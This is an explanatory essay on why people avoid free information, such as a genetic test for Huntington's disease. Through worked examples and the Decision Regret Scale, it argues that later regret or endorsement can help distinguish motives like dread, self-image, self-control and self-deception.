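# What Later Regret Can Reveal About Why People Avoid Information

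## What is information avoidance, and how is it explained?

Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something that one knows one could learn. For example, some people at risk of a hereditary illness turn down genetic tests, some investors stop logging in to their accounts when the market falls, and some teachers leave their student ratings unread. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study information avoidance mainly because it seems like a mistake, since free information should be useful or, at worst, make no difference. They have several explanations, which differ on what people gain from not knowing and so may also differ on how those people will see the choice years later.

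Suppose a thirty-year-old named Ruth has a father with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age. Her mother does not carry the mutation, so Ruth has a 50% chance of having inherited it. A clinic offers her a blood test that would tell her whether she did, but she declines, even though the test is free and the result would be kept confidential, including from insurers.

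People can lack information without refusing it as she did. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a survey of research in economics and psychology, uses the term "active avoidance" only when a person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would decline it even if access were free. This excludes a man who has never heard of the test and a woman who skips it only because the clinic charges $500.

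It is hard to tell who would decline free information, because almost all information takes some time or money to get, and people can use that as an excuse rather than admit they don't want to know. The clearest evidence comes from people who pay to avoid information. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which participants could be tested for two types of herpes virus. 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first type, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants thought was more serious.

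### Why free information should never hurt

Ruth's refusal is puzzling because the test would help her choose between saving for a long life and spending her money and time while she is well. Suppose we score how her life goes from 0 to 100. Saving scores 100 if she is healthy and 30 if she carries the mutation, while spending early scores 60 either way. Without the test, she would save, because at even odds saving scores 65 on average. With the test, she would save after a good result and spend early after a bad one, which raises her average by 15 points to 80.

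A poorer test would be worth less, but never less than zero. If it were right only 60% of the time, a bad result would still just tip her into spending early, and the test would be worth one point. At 55% she would go on saving whatever it showed, and it would be worth nothing. The value cannot go negative because Ruth can always keep to the plan she would have followed anyway. Write p(k) for the probability of result k, and EU(a | k) for the expected score of plan a once she has learned k. Then:

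value of the test = Σ p(k) · max EU(a | k) − max Σ p(k) · EU(a | k)

The first term is the average of the best scores, and the second is the best average score. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* reduces the standard proof to the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

The theorem is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, worked on the more general problem of when one source of information is better than another. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) explains that if one experiment ranks above another in Blackwell's order, anyone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises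 expected utility does at least as well with it, whatever decision they face. A test that reveals nothing ranks lowest in that order. So if Ruth strictly prefers no test to this one, she is not both revising her beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximising expected utility.

But the theorem has conditions, and each explanation of avoidance drops at least one of them. According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, looking must have no downside that the person cares about, and it must not affect the events that determine whether her plans succeed. Afterwards she must update by Bayes' rule and choose whatever maximises expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists dynamic consistency, which means roughly that the later self carries out what the earlier self would have wanted.

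These conditions fail in ordinary life. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography has good reason not to find out who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the book. The freedom to carry on as before also matters. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, under a cautious decision rule based on guaranteed value, free information can do harm if the agent cannot ignore it. Ruth can ignore a bad result when she fills in her pension forms, but she probably cannot keep it out of her mind at night.

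### What Ruth might gain by not knowing

The most familiar explanation is that Ruth wants to escape a feeling. Economists use the term belief-based utility for the pleasure or pain a belief brings in itself, apart from anything it leads a person to do. Anticipatory utility is the part that concerns the future, the hope or dread a person feels now. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended standard expected utility theory to include such feelings.

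Suppose that knowing she is a carrier would give Ruth 60 points of dread, living with even odds gives her 10, and a clear result would give her none. The test is now worth 80 minus an average of 30, or 50, to her. Refusing is worth 65 minus 10, or 55, so she refuses. If her dread rose in proportion to the odds, even odds would give her 30 points, and she should take the test. Dread therefore makes ignorance attractive only if the bad answer would add more dread than the good answer would remove. People are also more willing to be tested when the result is useful. Golman and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi in which between 33 and 47% of people were willing to have a test when no treatment existed, and between 80 and 93% when one did.

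Ruth may instead worry about what sort of person she is. Perhaps she thinks of herself as honest, and wants children with a man who knows nothing of her father's illness. If she got a bad result, she would have to tell him and her brother. Golman and colleagues report a survey of Jewish women in which 85% saw a duty to inform relatives at risk of a disease, even one that nobody can prevent. If Ruth knew and kept quiet, she would learn something unpleasant about her character, but her silence would prove much less if she didn't know. Choosing partly for what the choice will show you about your own character is called self-signalling, and in Ruth's case ignorance would protect her self-image.

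In the classic experiment, by Dana, Weber and Kuang, one player chose between 6 and 5 units of money for themselves. The other player would get 1 or 5 units, but the chooser did not know which amount went with which option. Choosers could find out privately and for free, and only 56% did. More choosers took the larger sum than in a version that showed both players' shares from the start. Grossman and van der Weele later modelled the behaviour as self-signalling, in which taking the money without looking reflects badly on the chooser, but less badly than taking it while knowing what the other player will get.

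Ruth might also decline the test because of what she would do after learning the result. Present bias is the habit of giving immediate rewards extra weight, so that people make sensible plans and break them when the moment comes. Someone with present bias resolves on Monday to save part of Friday's pay, then spends it on Friday. Ruth may know she has this bias and expect that after a bad result she would spend all her money in two years, leaving nothing for the care she would need. Her life as a carrier would then score 20 instead of 60. Her average score would be 60 with the test and 65 without it, so she declines it to keep her later self from overspending.

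Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed because knowing would change what one's later self, or other people, will do. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, showed that a person whose preferences shift over time may stop learning even when information is freely available. Ignorance can also motivate people. Huck, Szech and Wenner gave people a tedious job that paid either €1 or €0.10 per task, and let some of them choose whether to learn the rate beforehand. Of those given the choice, 31.6% declined. They did as much work as people who knew they were on the high rate, and clearly more than people who knew they were on the low one.

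The fourth possibility is that Ruth has already decided that she is fine. Self-deception means holding a belief, or a false account of one's own motives, because one wants it to be true and despite the evidence one has. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues use Huntington's disease to distinguish this from ordinary dread. A person who follows Bayes' rule and skips the test must continue to believe that their risk is 50%. In a second family of models, an untested person can believe any figure from 0 to 100%, and only a test removes that freedom. If Ruth dreads the answer, she still admits that her odds are even, but if she is deceiving herself, she has convinced herself that her risk is lower and refuses the test to protect that belief.

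*Subjective functions* (2025) cites work by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, which found that people at risk of carrying the mutation tend to underestimate that risk and avoid testing. Their study also found that untested people made life decisions indistinguishable from those of people who had tested negative, and very different from those of people who knew they had the mutation.

### Overlapping labels

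The boundaries between these four are not strict. A review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, also called *Information Avoidance*, notes that researchers define information avoidance in several ways and that its proposed causes overlap. The two best-known ways of sorting the explanations also divide them differently.

Golman and colleagues divide motives for avoiding information into hedonic ones, where the information would feel bad, and strategic ones, where it would change the behaviour of the person or somebody else. Their many hedonic motives include the fear of regret. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, instead classify motives by what ignorance increases: the pleasantness of one's beliefs, their consistency with each other and with one's identity, or the quality of one's decisions. The two schemes treat dread in much the same way but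 differ on self-image. Golman and colleagues discuss the money-sharing experiment under "abdicating responsibility", a strategic motive that concerns only oneself, but concede that it would fit equally well among the strategies aimed at other people. Brown and Walasek put it under identity, along with self-control.

"Strategic" is the most confusing term because researchers use it in different ways. Carrillo and Mariotti use it for ignorance that restrains a person's later self. *Strategic self-ignorance*, an experiment with restaurant-style meals, describes nearly the reverse, ignorance as an excuse to over-indulge. In that experiment, 58% of the diners ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Trimmer and colleagues reserve the word for cases in which looking at the information would also send a signal to others. In *Ignorance by choice*,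 a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues use "willful ignorance" for cases in which people avoid learning how their actions affect others and use that as an excuse to be selfish. These motives can overlap, as in the model behind the meal experiment, which combines present bias with a wish to avoid guilt.

### Why the refusal does not settle the motive

Under all four explanations, Ruth declines the same test, quite possibly in the same words. She could say "I'd rather not know" because she is frightened, or because she is guarding her conscience or her savings. Asking her why may not help much. Brown and Walasek point to the large body of psychology showing that people can be unaware of the reasons for what they do, or mistaken about them, and someone who is deceiving herself is especially unlikely to give a reliable account.

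How a person lives after refusing a test is also weaker evidence of why she refused than one might hope. Untested people who plan like the healthy may have convinced themselves that they are healthy, but they may also be like Ruth in the calculation above, who believed her odds were even, did not deceive herself, and still chose to save for a long life, just as she would have after a negative result. Where choices come in degrees, someone who honestly believes the odds are even ought to plan somewhere between the two tested groups. The finding of Oster and colleagues is therefore some evidence of self-deception, and the low estimates of risk are stronger evidence, but we can't tell from either why a particular person refused.

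Experimenters can remove a motive and see whether people still avoid the information, which no one can do with Ruth. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023) did this with 6,421 participants, adding control conditions that removed any role for self-image and changed as little else as possible. Image mattered, but substantially less than one might have expected from the earlier literature. A good deal of behaviour that had looked like image protection must therefore have had some other source.

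In thirty or forty years, she will very probably know the answer without a test, because she will either have fallen ill or stayed well. She will also have an opinion about the choice she made at thirty. If she declined the test to get something, whether calm, a good opinion of herself, or control over her own spending, that opinion should depend at least partly on whether she got it and whether she still thinks it was worth having. Later regret therefore looks like useful extra evidence about her motive, which we can't tell from the refusal alone.

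## What does it mean to regret not having looked?

Suppose Ruth is now fifty-five and has just been diagnosed with Huntington's disease. When a friend brings up the test she declined at thirty, Ruth says she is sorry she never found out. She could mean several things, and only some of them are relevant to why she refused.

Regret is the judgement or feeling, after a choice, that another option would have been better. Endorsement is the opposite judgement, here that not looking was the better choice. The questionnaire in *The Regret Elements Scale* measures the feeling and the judgement as separate components of regret. Ruth might make the judgement without the feeling, calmly concluding that she should have taken the test. The measure below concerns the judgement.

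### Disappointment, guilt and changes of taste

Economists who modelled regret in the 1980s distinguished it from disappointment by what people compare their situation with. People feel regret when they compare it with what another choice would have brought, and disappointment when they compare it with what better luck would have brought. Ruth is disappointed that she inherited the mutation, which no choice of hers could have prevented. She regrets having saved for an old age she will not reach, because she would not have done so if she had taken the test. In *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues similarly link regret to decisions that look wrong in retrospect and disappointment to results that fall short of expectations.

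People's feelings don't divide as neatly as the economists' distinction does. In their review *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2005) know of only one direct test of it, and that test failed to confirm it. So when Ruth says she is sorry, she may be partly sorry about her genes.

Guilt concerns a wrong, usually one done to somebody else. If Ruth had a daughter without taking the test, she may feel guilty towards her daughter and still think her own life was better for not knowing.

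A change of taste is harder to separate from regret. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes wanting above all to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24, and later having no such desire, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. At thirty, Ruth may likewise have cared most about carefree years, whereas she now cares most about security. She would take the test today, but she needn't think she chose badly then. Parfit distinguishes this from a change of mind, in which a person rejects the value judgement behind the old desire. If Ruth now believes that living in ignorance is cowardly, she has changed her mind and may well regret her choice. To work out her motive, it therefore helps to ask whether refusing gave her what she wanted at the time, as well as whether she would refuse again.

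### Regretting the result and regretting the choice

A patient who skipped a scan might later complain about the result ("I lost treatment time") or about how they chose ("I should have faced it"). Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, built decision justification theory on this difference. In their theory, the two core components of regret are comparing the outcome with something better and blaming oneself for having chosen poorly.

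Connolly and Reb divide the self-blame further into option regret, which is about the alternative a person chose, and process regret, which is about how they reached the decision, for instance in haste. The theory holds that after a poor outcome, people ask whether the choice or the process was justified, and that they feel regret if it wasn't, with stronger regret for more serious outcomes.

In one experiment that Connolly and Reb describe, people read about students who all ended up in a mediocre section of a course, some after starting in a better one. Participants expected students whom a computer had moved down to feel considerable regret, even though those students had made no decision. They expected even more regret from students who had chosen to move, presumably because those students would blame themselves.

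Other experiments varied the justification for the choice. People considered a football coach whose team had just lost, and they expected him to feel more regret if he had changed a winning team, or if he had left a losing team alone. In these experiments, people predicted someone else's regret, which is weaker evidence than the regret they feel about their own choices.

Connolly and Reb cite two small studies of people who had taken genetic tests for cancer risk. In one, 8 of 19 patients thought the disadvantages of knowing outweighed the benefits, yet only one regretted the test. In the other, most of the 24 participants reported more worry, but none regretted being screened. Connolly and Reb suggest the patients may have felt they had done the right thing. If so, people can believe a choice left them worse off and still not regret it, provided they can justify it.

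People who refused to look may find that harder. To most people, deciding carefully largely means gathering information, so someone who regrets choosing not to look will often regret the decision process too. The exception is a person who thought hard about whether to know and decided against it. Ruth could have spent a year talking to a genetic counsellor before she declined, or she could have left the clinic's letter in a drawer. The diagnosis should hurt in both cases, but the theory implies that she would blame herself more in the second.

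People also seem to need a prompt before they blame themselves. The economist Robert Sugden imagined a party-goer who drives home drunk, arrives safely and is later tortured by the decision. Connolly and Reb doubt that he is typical, because considerable evidence suggests that people look for causes and criticise their choices mainly after bad outcomes. If Ruth had stayed well, she might never have asked herself whether she was right to refuse, and we could learn little from her lack of regret.

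### A simple measure

To compare the explanations of avoidance, it helps to put the judgement into numbers:

regret = what looking would have given − what not looking gave

A positive number means regret, a negative number means endorsement, and zero means that looking would have made no difference. The formula leaves out self-blame, which may make the feeling stronger or weaker than the calculated number.

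We can calculate Ruth's regret from the earlier scores, counting only how her life turned out. She saved and turned out to be a carrier, so she scored 30. With the test, she would have spent early and scored 60, so her regret is the difference, 30. If she had stayed well, she would have scored 100 with or without the test, and her regret would be zero.

The number depends on three things, and a regret pattern is the set of values it takes as they vary.

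One is the later news, which is the truth Ruth avoided, if it comes out anyway. News is good or bad relative to what the person expected, and since Ruth thought her odds were even, illness is bad news and lasting health is good news. If she still has no news at forty, she can only average the two cases, which gives a regret of 15. What she feels may differ from that average. *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) reports Feiler and Müller-Trede's finding that people may regret a decision less when they can see the alternative they gave up than when it stays unknown. A diagnosis would show Ruth what the test would have found, but she would still have to imagine the rest of the alternative, the twenty-five years she would have lived after hearing the result.

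The second is when the question is asked. At thirty-five, Ruth still has whatever she gained from not knowing, and most of the harm lies ahead. By fifty-five this has reversed. Regret might also grow over the years whatever the motive was. Gilovich and Medvec, whose work Connolly and Reb cite, found that people regret actions more in the short term and failures to act more in the long term, and not looking is usually a failure to act.

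The third is the standard of judgement. Looking back, Ruth has to decide whether her past feelings count as well as lasting results, and whether to judge by what she knew then or what she knows now.

### Do past feelings count?

Ruth's score of 30 leaves out how she felt in the years between. In the earlier example, knowing she was a carrier would have caused her 60 points of dread, while living with even odds caused her 10. If she counts the 50 points she was spared, her regret falls from 30 to −20, and she endorses her refusal. Her regret changes only because she has decided that past dread matters, since the facts and her memory of them are the same.

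Parfit tests how much past suffering matters to us by imagining a patient who wakes up in hospital, unable to remember the recent past. He came for surgery that is safe but painful. The surgeon cannot use an anaesthetic, and a drug afterwards removes the memory. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but not which. He hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation. Parfit thought most of us would share this preference, although it means a life with nine more hours of pain.

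The example doesn't depend on the patient forgetting his pain. In a second version, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. He would rather have had five hours of pain with none to come than two hours with another hour to come. Parfit called this attitude the bias towards the future.

His patient is not judging a past choice, but the same attitude easily extends to such judgments. If Ruth has a strong bias towards the future, at fifty-five she will give little weight to the dread she escaped in her thirties and full weight to the money she now needs for care. Her regret moves back towards 30. At thirty-five, with the same values, she might have endorsed her refusal.

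Parfit objects to two arguments that might show which of these two judges is wrong. The first defends the older Ruth on the ground that nobody can change the past, so it makes sense to care less about it. Parfit replies that we also care about future pain we cannot change. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon is still greatly relieved when it is over. The second argument condemns the younger Ruth for favouring the near future, on the ground that the timing of a pain cannot matter in itself. Parfit points out that it would also condemn anyone who is relieved that a pain is over, which most of us find hard to believe.

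Philosophers still disagree about whether future bias is rational. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, says that recent critics have argued effectively against its rationality, but thinks their cases support only a limited rejection of it. Phillips argues that such preferences cannot be judged rational or irrational. Until someone settles the matter, we can't dismiss what Ruth thinks at either age as a mistake.

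Economists reached a related conclusion by studying saving. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) question the usual practice of using the market interest rate to measure how much society should care about the future. That rate reflects people's preferences when they choose, but they may later wish they had chosen differently, which Caplin and Leahy call retrospective time inconsistency. They conclude that if people come to regret how much they once spent, policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

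This regret is hard to avoid. Suppose that at thirty Ruth values a pleasure at fifty-five half as much as the same pleasure now, and saves accordingly. To agree with that decision at fifty-five, she would have to value a pleasure she had at thirty twice as much as a present one. If she values it any less, she will wish she had saved more. In general, if the young person multiplies the value of later pleasures by d, the old person must multiply the value of earlier ones by 1/d to agree, and 1/d is greater than 1 whenever d is less than 1.

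Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, concludes from Caplin and Leahy's model that regret is a core feature of rational decision making, even for people whose plans are dynamically consistent. So an older person who wishes their younger self had been more patient is not necessarily present-biased. Caplin and Leahy write about spending, but their reasoning should also apply to ignorance when its benefits come early and its harms come late. We should then expect some regret from older people who refused to look, even if they acted exactly as they had planned.

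### What she knew then and what she knows now

Parfit also separates what a person has most reason to do from what it is rational to do given their beliefs. If someone has poisoned my wine, I have most reason not to drink it. If I have no reason to suspect poison, I am not irrational to drink it. Someone looking back at a choice can use either standard, and Ruth's numbers come out differently under each. If she counts lasting results only, her regret is:

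| | No news yet | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on what she knows now | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Judged on what she knew at thirty | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the second row the news makes no difference. At thirty, the test would have raised her average score from 65 to 80, and nothing that happened later can change that. In the first row, her regret follows her luck, but its average over the two kinds of news is still 15. This holds generally. If p(k) is the probability beforehand of news k, and R(k) is the regret a person has after k when judging on what they know now, then

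Σ p(k) · R(k) = the value of looking, as judged beforehand

provided that the person counts the same things at both times. Refusing was a mistake by the person's own lights if this sum is positive. But each person gets only one kind of news, and so sees only one term of the sum.

This is why regret doesn't prove that a choice was a mistake. Suppose the clinic had charged Ruth a fee worth 20 points to her. The test would have added only 15 on average, so she would have been right to refuse. If she then fell ill, she would see that paying would have left her with 40 points instead of 30, and her regret would be 10. If she stayed well, she would have avoided a pointless fee, and the measure would be −20. About half of the people in her position would regret a refusal that was right for all of them. The same can happen when looking is free but has some other drawback, such as fear.

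Sommovilla (2025), in *How Might the Use of Shared Decision-Making With a Patient Mitigate Surgeon Regret*, notes that surgeons too may feel regret when high-risk patients do badly, even if nobody made an error.

Endorsement can mislead us in the same way. Suppose the test had been right only 60% of the time, which made it worth one point to Ruth. If she was healthy but would have got a false bad result, taking the test would have led her to spend early and score 60 instead of 100. Refusing it gained her 40 points, even though it was the worse choice when she made it.

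### The Decision Regret Scale

Researchers rarely ask people to separate these judgements. Medical researchers usually use the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues validated in 2003. It measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision, according to *Decision Regret Scale*, a page from the Ottawa hospital research institute (OHRI) that distributes it. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* has a version for decisions about genetic testing, which would suit Ruth, and advises researchers to use it once people can reflect on the effects of their decision.

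Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, list the five statements, which run roughly as follows:

1. I decided rightly.
2. I regret the choice.
3. Given the decision again, I would choose the same way.
4. My choice harmed me a great deal.
5. I decided wisely.

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researcher subtracts 1 from each rating, multiplies by 25, reverses the scores for statements 2 and 4, and averages all five. The final score ranges from 0 (no regret) to 100 (high regret). The PhenX Toolkit's scoring note omits the reversal and the averaging, so following it exactly would give a patient with no regret a score of 200.

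The statement about harm mostly concerns the outcome, while the one about wisdom mostly concerns the choice and how the person made it. So two people can get the same score for opposite reasons. Suppose two women both answer "neither agree nor disagree" to the first three statements. The first strongly agrees that refusing the test did her a lot of harm and that it was wise. The second strongly disagrees with both. Both women score 50, though the first regrets only the result and the second regrets only the way she chose.

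People's answers to the five statements do tend to correlate. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave the scale to Italian university students who had imagined everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house. All five statements fitted a single underlying factor. But refusing a genetic test could be a wise decision and still cause harm, which is seldom true of chores. Connolly and Reb wanted separate measures of each kind of regret. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn, in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles and concluded that no existing instrument measured regret comprehensively.

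Low scores are also easy to misread. To score 0, a person must strongly agree that the decision was right and wise. Someone who merely agrees with every favourable statement, and disagrees with the other two, scores 25 without expressing any regret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues classify scores from 5 to 25 as "mild regret", and put 45% of their 258 patients in that group, though they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on cut-offs. *Adolescents' Experiences With Sequencing for Genetic Predisposition in Pediatric Cancer* extends the mild range to 35, while *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a survey of 1,373 Canadians, classifies any score above 25 as an important level of regret. That survey's headline figure, that 84.3% had decision regret, includes every score above zero.

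*Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis* avoids some of this by using only the second statement, which its investigators considered the most direct. But people responding to "I regret the choice that was made" must still decide for themselves whether past feelings count. The third statement also doesn't specify whether Ruth, if she were choosing again, would know what she knows now.

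## What regret follows if people avoid information to escape dread?

People who refuse a test out of dread gain some calmer years, which are over by the time they learn the truth. If they count those years when they look back, they should endorse the refusal after bad news and regret it after good news. If they count only lasting results, they should regret the refusal after bad news, and good news should make no difference. Both predictions follow from how economists model dread.

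### How dread can outweigh a useful result

Caplin and Leahy's 2001 model has two periods. In the first, a person decides whether to learn something about the future, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and feels hope or dread about what she now expects. In the second, the outcome occurs. Her well-being in the first period depends partly on her beliefs, so she has to consider how the information would make her feel as well as what she could do with it.

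Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, applied this model to a patient who can get a free diagnosis, partly to explain two puzzling findings by Lerman and colleagues. In one study, 40% of high-risk patients declined a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer. In the other, 57% declined to learn their test result for a type of colon cancer, although the results were free and anonymous.

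In Kőszegi's model, s is the best health the patient can reach given what is wrong with her, and l is what she loses if her treatment doesn't fit the diagnosis. Without a diagnosis, she picks t*, the treatment that works best on average. Her feelings, u, depend on the health she expects. Writing E for an average, she refuses the diagnosis when:

u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)])

The left side is the emotional harm the information does her, and the right side is her gain from better treatment, including the comfort of expecting better health. The right side is never negative, so she refuses the information only if knowing would hurt more on average than it helps.

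Whether information hurts depends on the shape of u. Information can't make a Bayesian more pessimistic on average, since her expectations already include the chance of a bad result. It can lower her average mood only if u is concave, which means that each further drop in expected health hurts more than the last. Chen (2024), in *Information Greenhouse*, interprets the same shape in terms of hope. A little hope helps someone who has none a lot, and each further bit helps less.

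Kőszegi's model implies that patients never avoid a diagnosis out of anxiety when doctors can fully treat whatever they find. Diarrhoea may come from food poisoning or a stomach virus, but the patient will recover either way, so neither diagnosis is bad news and the left side of the formula is zero. Anxiety also can't explain why people neglect sunscreen, since they can put it on without learning anything. So if someone regrets ignoring a curable condition, dread is a poor explanation of why she ignored it, unless she didn't know there was a cure.

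The model also implies that patients will almost never avoid news that can barely change their beliefs, as long as it improves their treatment. A woman may readily show her doctor an inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer, yet be too frightened to mention a lump. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suggests the opposite, because she has more to gain from a diagnosis of the lump. Kőszegi cites a finding by Caplan that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or fading. Dread may not be the only reason they waited, but standard cost-benefit models have trouble explaining the delay.

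### What Ruth would think afterwards

Kőszegi's model ends when the outcome arrives, so it contains no prediction about regret. The example below adds one, but its numbers and conclusions do not come from Kőszegi or from Caplin and Leahy.

Ruth's chance of carrying the mutation is still one half, but we now use smaller numbers. During the years of waiting, knowing that she is a carrier would cost her 10 points of dread, and knowing that she isn't would cost her nothing. Not knowing costs her 3. If she is a carrier, early knowledge would also let her plan, which is worth 3 points. So:

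looking = ½ × (−10 + 3) + ½ × 0 = −3.5

not looking = −3

She declines the test because not looking scores half a point better than looking. Suppose she later judges that choice and counts her past feelings. If she has fallen ill, she endorses her refusal by 4 points, since looking would have given her −7 and not looking gave her −3. If she has stayed well, looking would have given her 0 instead of −3, so she regrets her refusal by 3 points because she worried for years about a disease she was never going to get.

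If she counts only lasting results, the dread drops out and only the planning is left. Illness then brings a regret of 3, and good health brings none. As before, positive numbers mean regret and negative numbers mean endorsement:

| | No news yet | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past feelings count | −0.5 | 3 | −4 |
| Only lasting results count | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The signs in the first row don't depend on the exact numbers. Someone who dreads an answer would rather hear good news than stay in doubt. If she also preferred bad news to doubt, she would have taken the test, because either result would leave her better off. Her refusal therefore shows that she thought bad news would be worse than doubt. If she was right, she endorses the refusal when the news turns out to be bad.

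Ruth also doesn't have to give her past feelings full weight. If she gives them a weight of w, between 0 and 1, her regret is 3 − 7w after bad news and 3w after good news. She endorses her refusal after bad news if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. She regrets refusing more after good news than after bad if w is above 0.3, so this can happen even if she mostly discounts her old worries.

We might not hear about that regret, though, because a healthy woman of fifty-five is likely to feel relieved and, as Connolly and Reb noted, people mostly criticise their choices after bad outcomes. The pattern also disappears if Ruth judges her refusal only by what she knew at thirty. Whatever happens to her, she then endorses it by half a point if past feelings count, or regrets it by 1.5 points if they don't.

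She could also regret her refusal after bad news because the test would have been more useful than she expected. Suppose that when she is forty, researchers discover a drug that helps only carriers who start it before they have symptoms, so knowing early would have been worth 8 points instead of 3. Looking would have given her −2 instead of −3, so she regrets her refusal by one point even if all her past dread counts.

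Another difficulty is that Ruth never experienced the dread of knowing. She remembers the 3 points of distress that doubt caused her, but she can only imagine the 10 points of dread she expected from a bad result. If she would have adjusted to that result and suffered only 6 points, looking and not looking would have been equally good for a carrier. She might still sincerely endorse her refusal, because she still believes she would have suffered the 10 points she feared at thirty.

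### Why the judgement can reverse

Ruth may move from the first row of the table to the second simply because her dread has ended. In the framework that Chen takes from Caplin and Leahy, we can think of the patient as two successive selves. The first decides whether to have the test and lives with the hope or dread that follows. The second decides on treatment when the outcome is close, after the first has already had all the benefits of ignorance. This second self counts only health and the cost of treatment. Chen uses the two selves to explain choices, not regret, but the second self applies the same standard that defines the table's second row.

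This reversal could start before Ruth has any news. Suppose her dread falls evenly over the years of waiting, and that she counts only what still lies ahead of her, as someone with a strong bias towards the future would. We can ignore the fact that each healthy year slightly improves her odds. If r is the share of the wait that remains, her regret at not having looked at thirty is:

½ × (3 − 10r) + 3r = 1.5 − 2r

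At the start, r is 1 and she endorses her refusal by half a point. After a quarter of the wait she is indifferent, and from then on she regrets refusing. If the wait lasts twenty-five years, she will be about thirty-six when she starts to wish she had taken the test.

But she may still refuse to take it now. If the value of planning shrinks in proportion to the time left, a test today gives a carrier 3r points of planning and 10r points of dread. Compared with staying in doubt, taking the test is worth ½ × (3r − 10r) + 3r, or −0.5r, which is negative until the wait is over. Ruth would wish she had looked years ago and still refuse to look. This is consistent, rather than weakness of will, because much of the dread from a test at thirty would now be behind her, while all the dread from a test today would lie ahead.

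### When waiting is pleasant

So far we have assumed that not knowing feels worse than good news, but some people enjoy suspense. Many expectant parents choose not to learn their baby's sex, and are glad they waited whether they have a girl or a boy. Suppose that doubt somehow gave Ruth 1 point of pleasure instead of taking away 3. If past feelings count, she would endorse her refusal by 8 points after bad news and by 1 after good news. She would no longer regret it after good news, because the years of doubt were better than the years of certainty would have been. If only lasting results count, nothing changes, and she still regrets her refusal by 3 points after bad news.

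A lottery experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two motives apart by looking at people's choices. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) let 194 participants choose whether to find out immediately or later if they had won a prize. Knowing early had no practical use. With $10 at stake, 36% gave up 50 cents to delay finding out. With $100 at stake, 25% did so, while 43% paid to find out immediately.

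The people who paid to wait may have enjoyed the suspense or wanted to put off disappointment. If we asked the winners afterwards, and they took into account how the wait felt, those who had enjoyed it should be glad they waited, and those who had dreaded losing should wish they had opened the envelope sooner. Asking the losers wouldn't distinguish the two motives, since losers with either motive should be glad they waited.

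### Do people avoid what they dread most?

In the same researchers' herpes experiment, 5% of participants paid to avoid learning their result for type 1 of the virus, and 16% paid to avoid it for type 2. Participants had already given blood when the researchers offered them this choice, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), where Tasoff worked, so a fear of needles can't explain why some refused their results.

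Several details suggest that dread led people to avoid the results. Of the participants, 93% thought the second type was worse, but on average they put their chance of having it at only 10%, compared with 34% for the first. They avoided the more serious result rather than the one they thought more likely. Golman and colleagues report that everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. When participants had to take one of the two tests, 62% of the avoiders gave up $10 to have the test for the milder virus, while 35% of those who had paid to learn a result gave up $10 to have the test for the more serious one.

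Other details weaken the case. The 5% and 16% figures appear to come from the half of the participants who did the herpes part before the lottery. Among all 194 participants, Ganguly and Tasoff report that 6.7% and 11.9% avoided their results, so avoidance less than doubled for the more feared virus instead of tripling, as in the headline result. Many more people gave up $10 to get their results, 23% for the first type and 25% for the second.

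The avoiders' accounts are also mixed. Ganguly and Tasoff asked all participants whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Of those who said no, 64% said a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress or anxiety. But a third worried that other people would find out, and a third did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. Yet 60% of the people who had paid to avoid a result said they would like to know. Some may have misunderstood the choices or been embarrassed to admit what they wanted.

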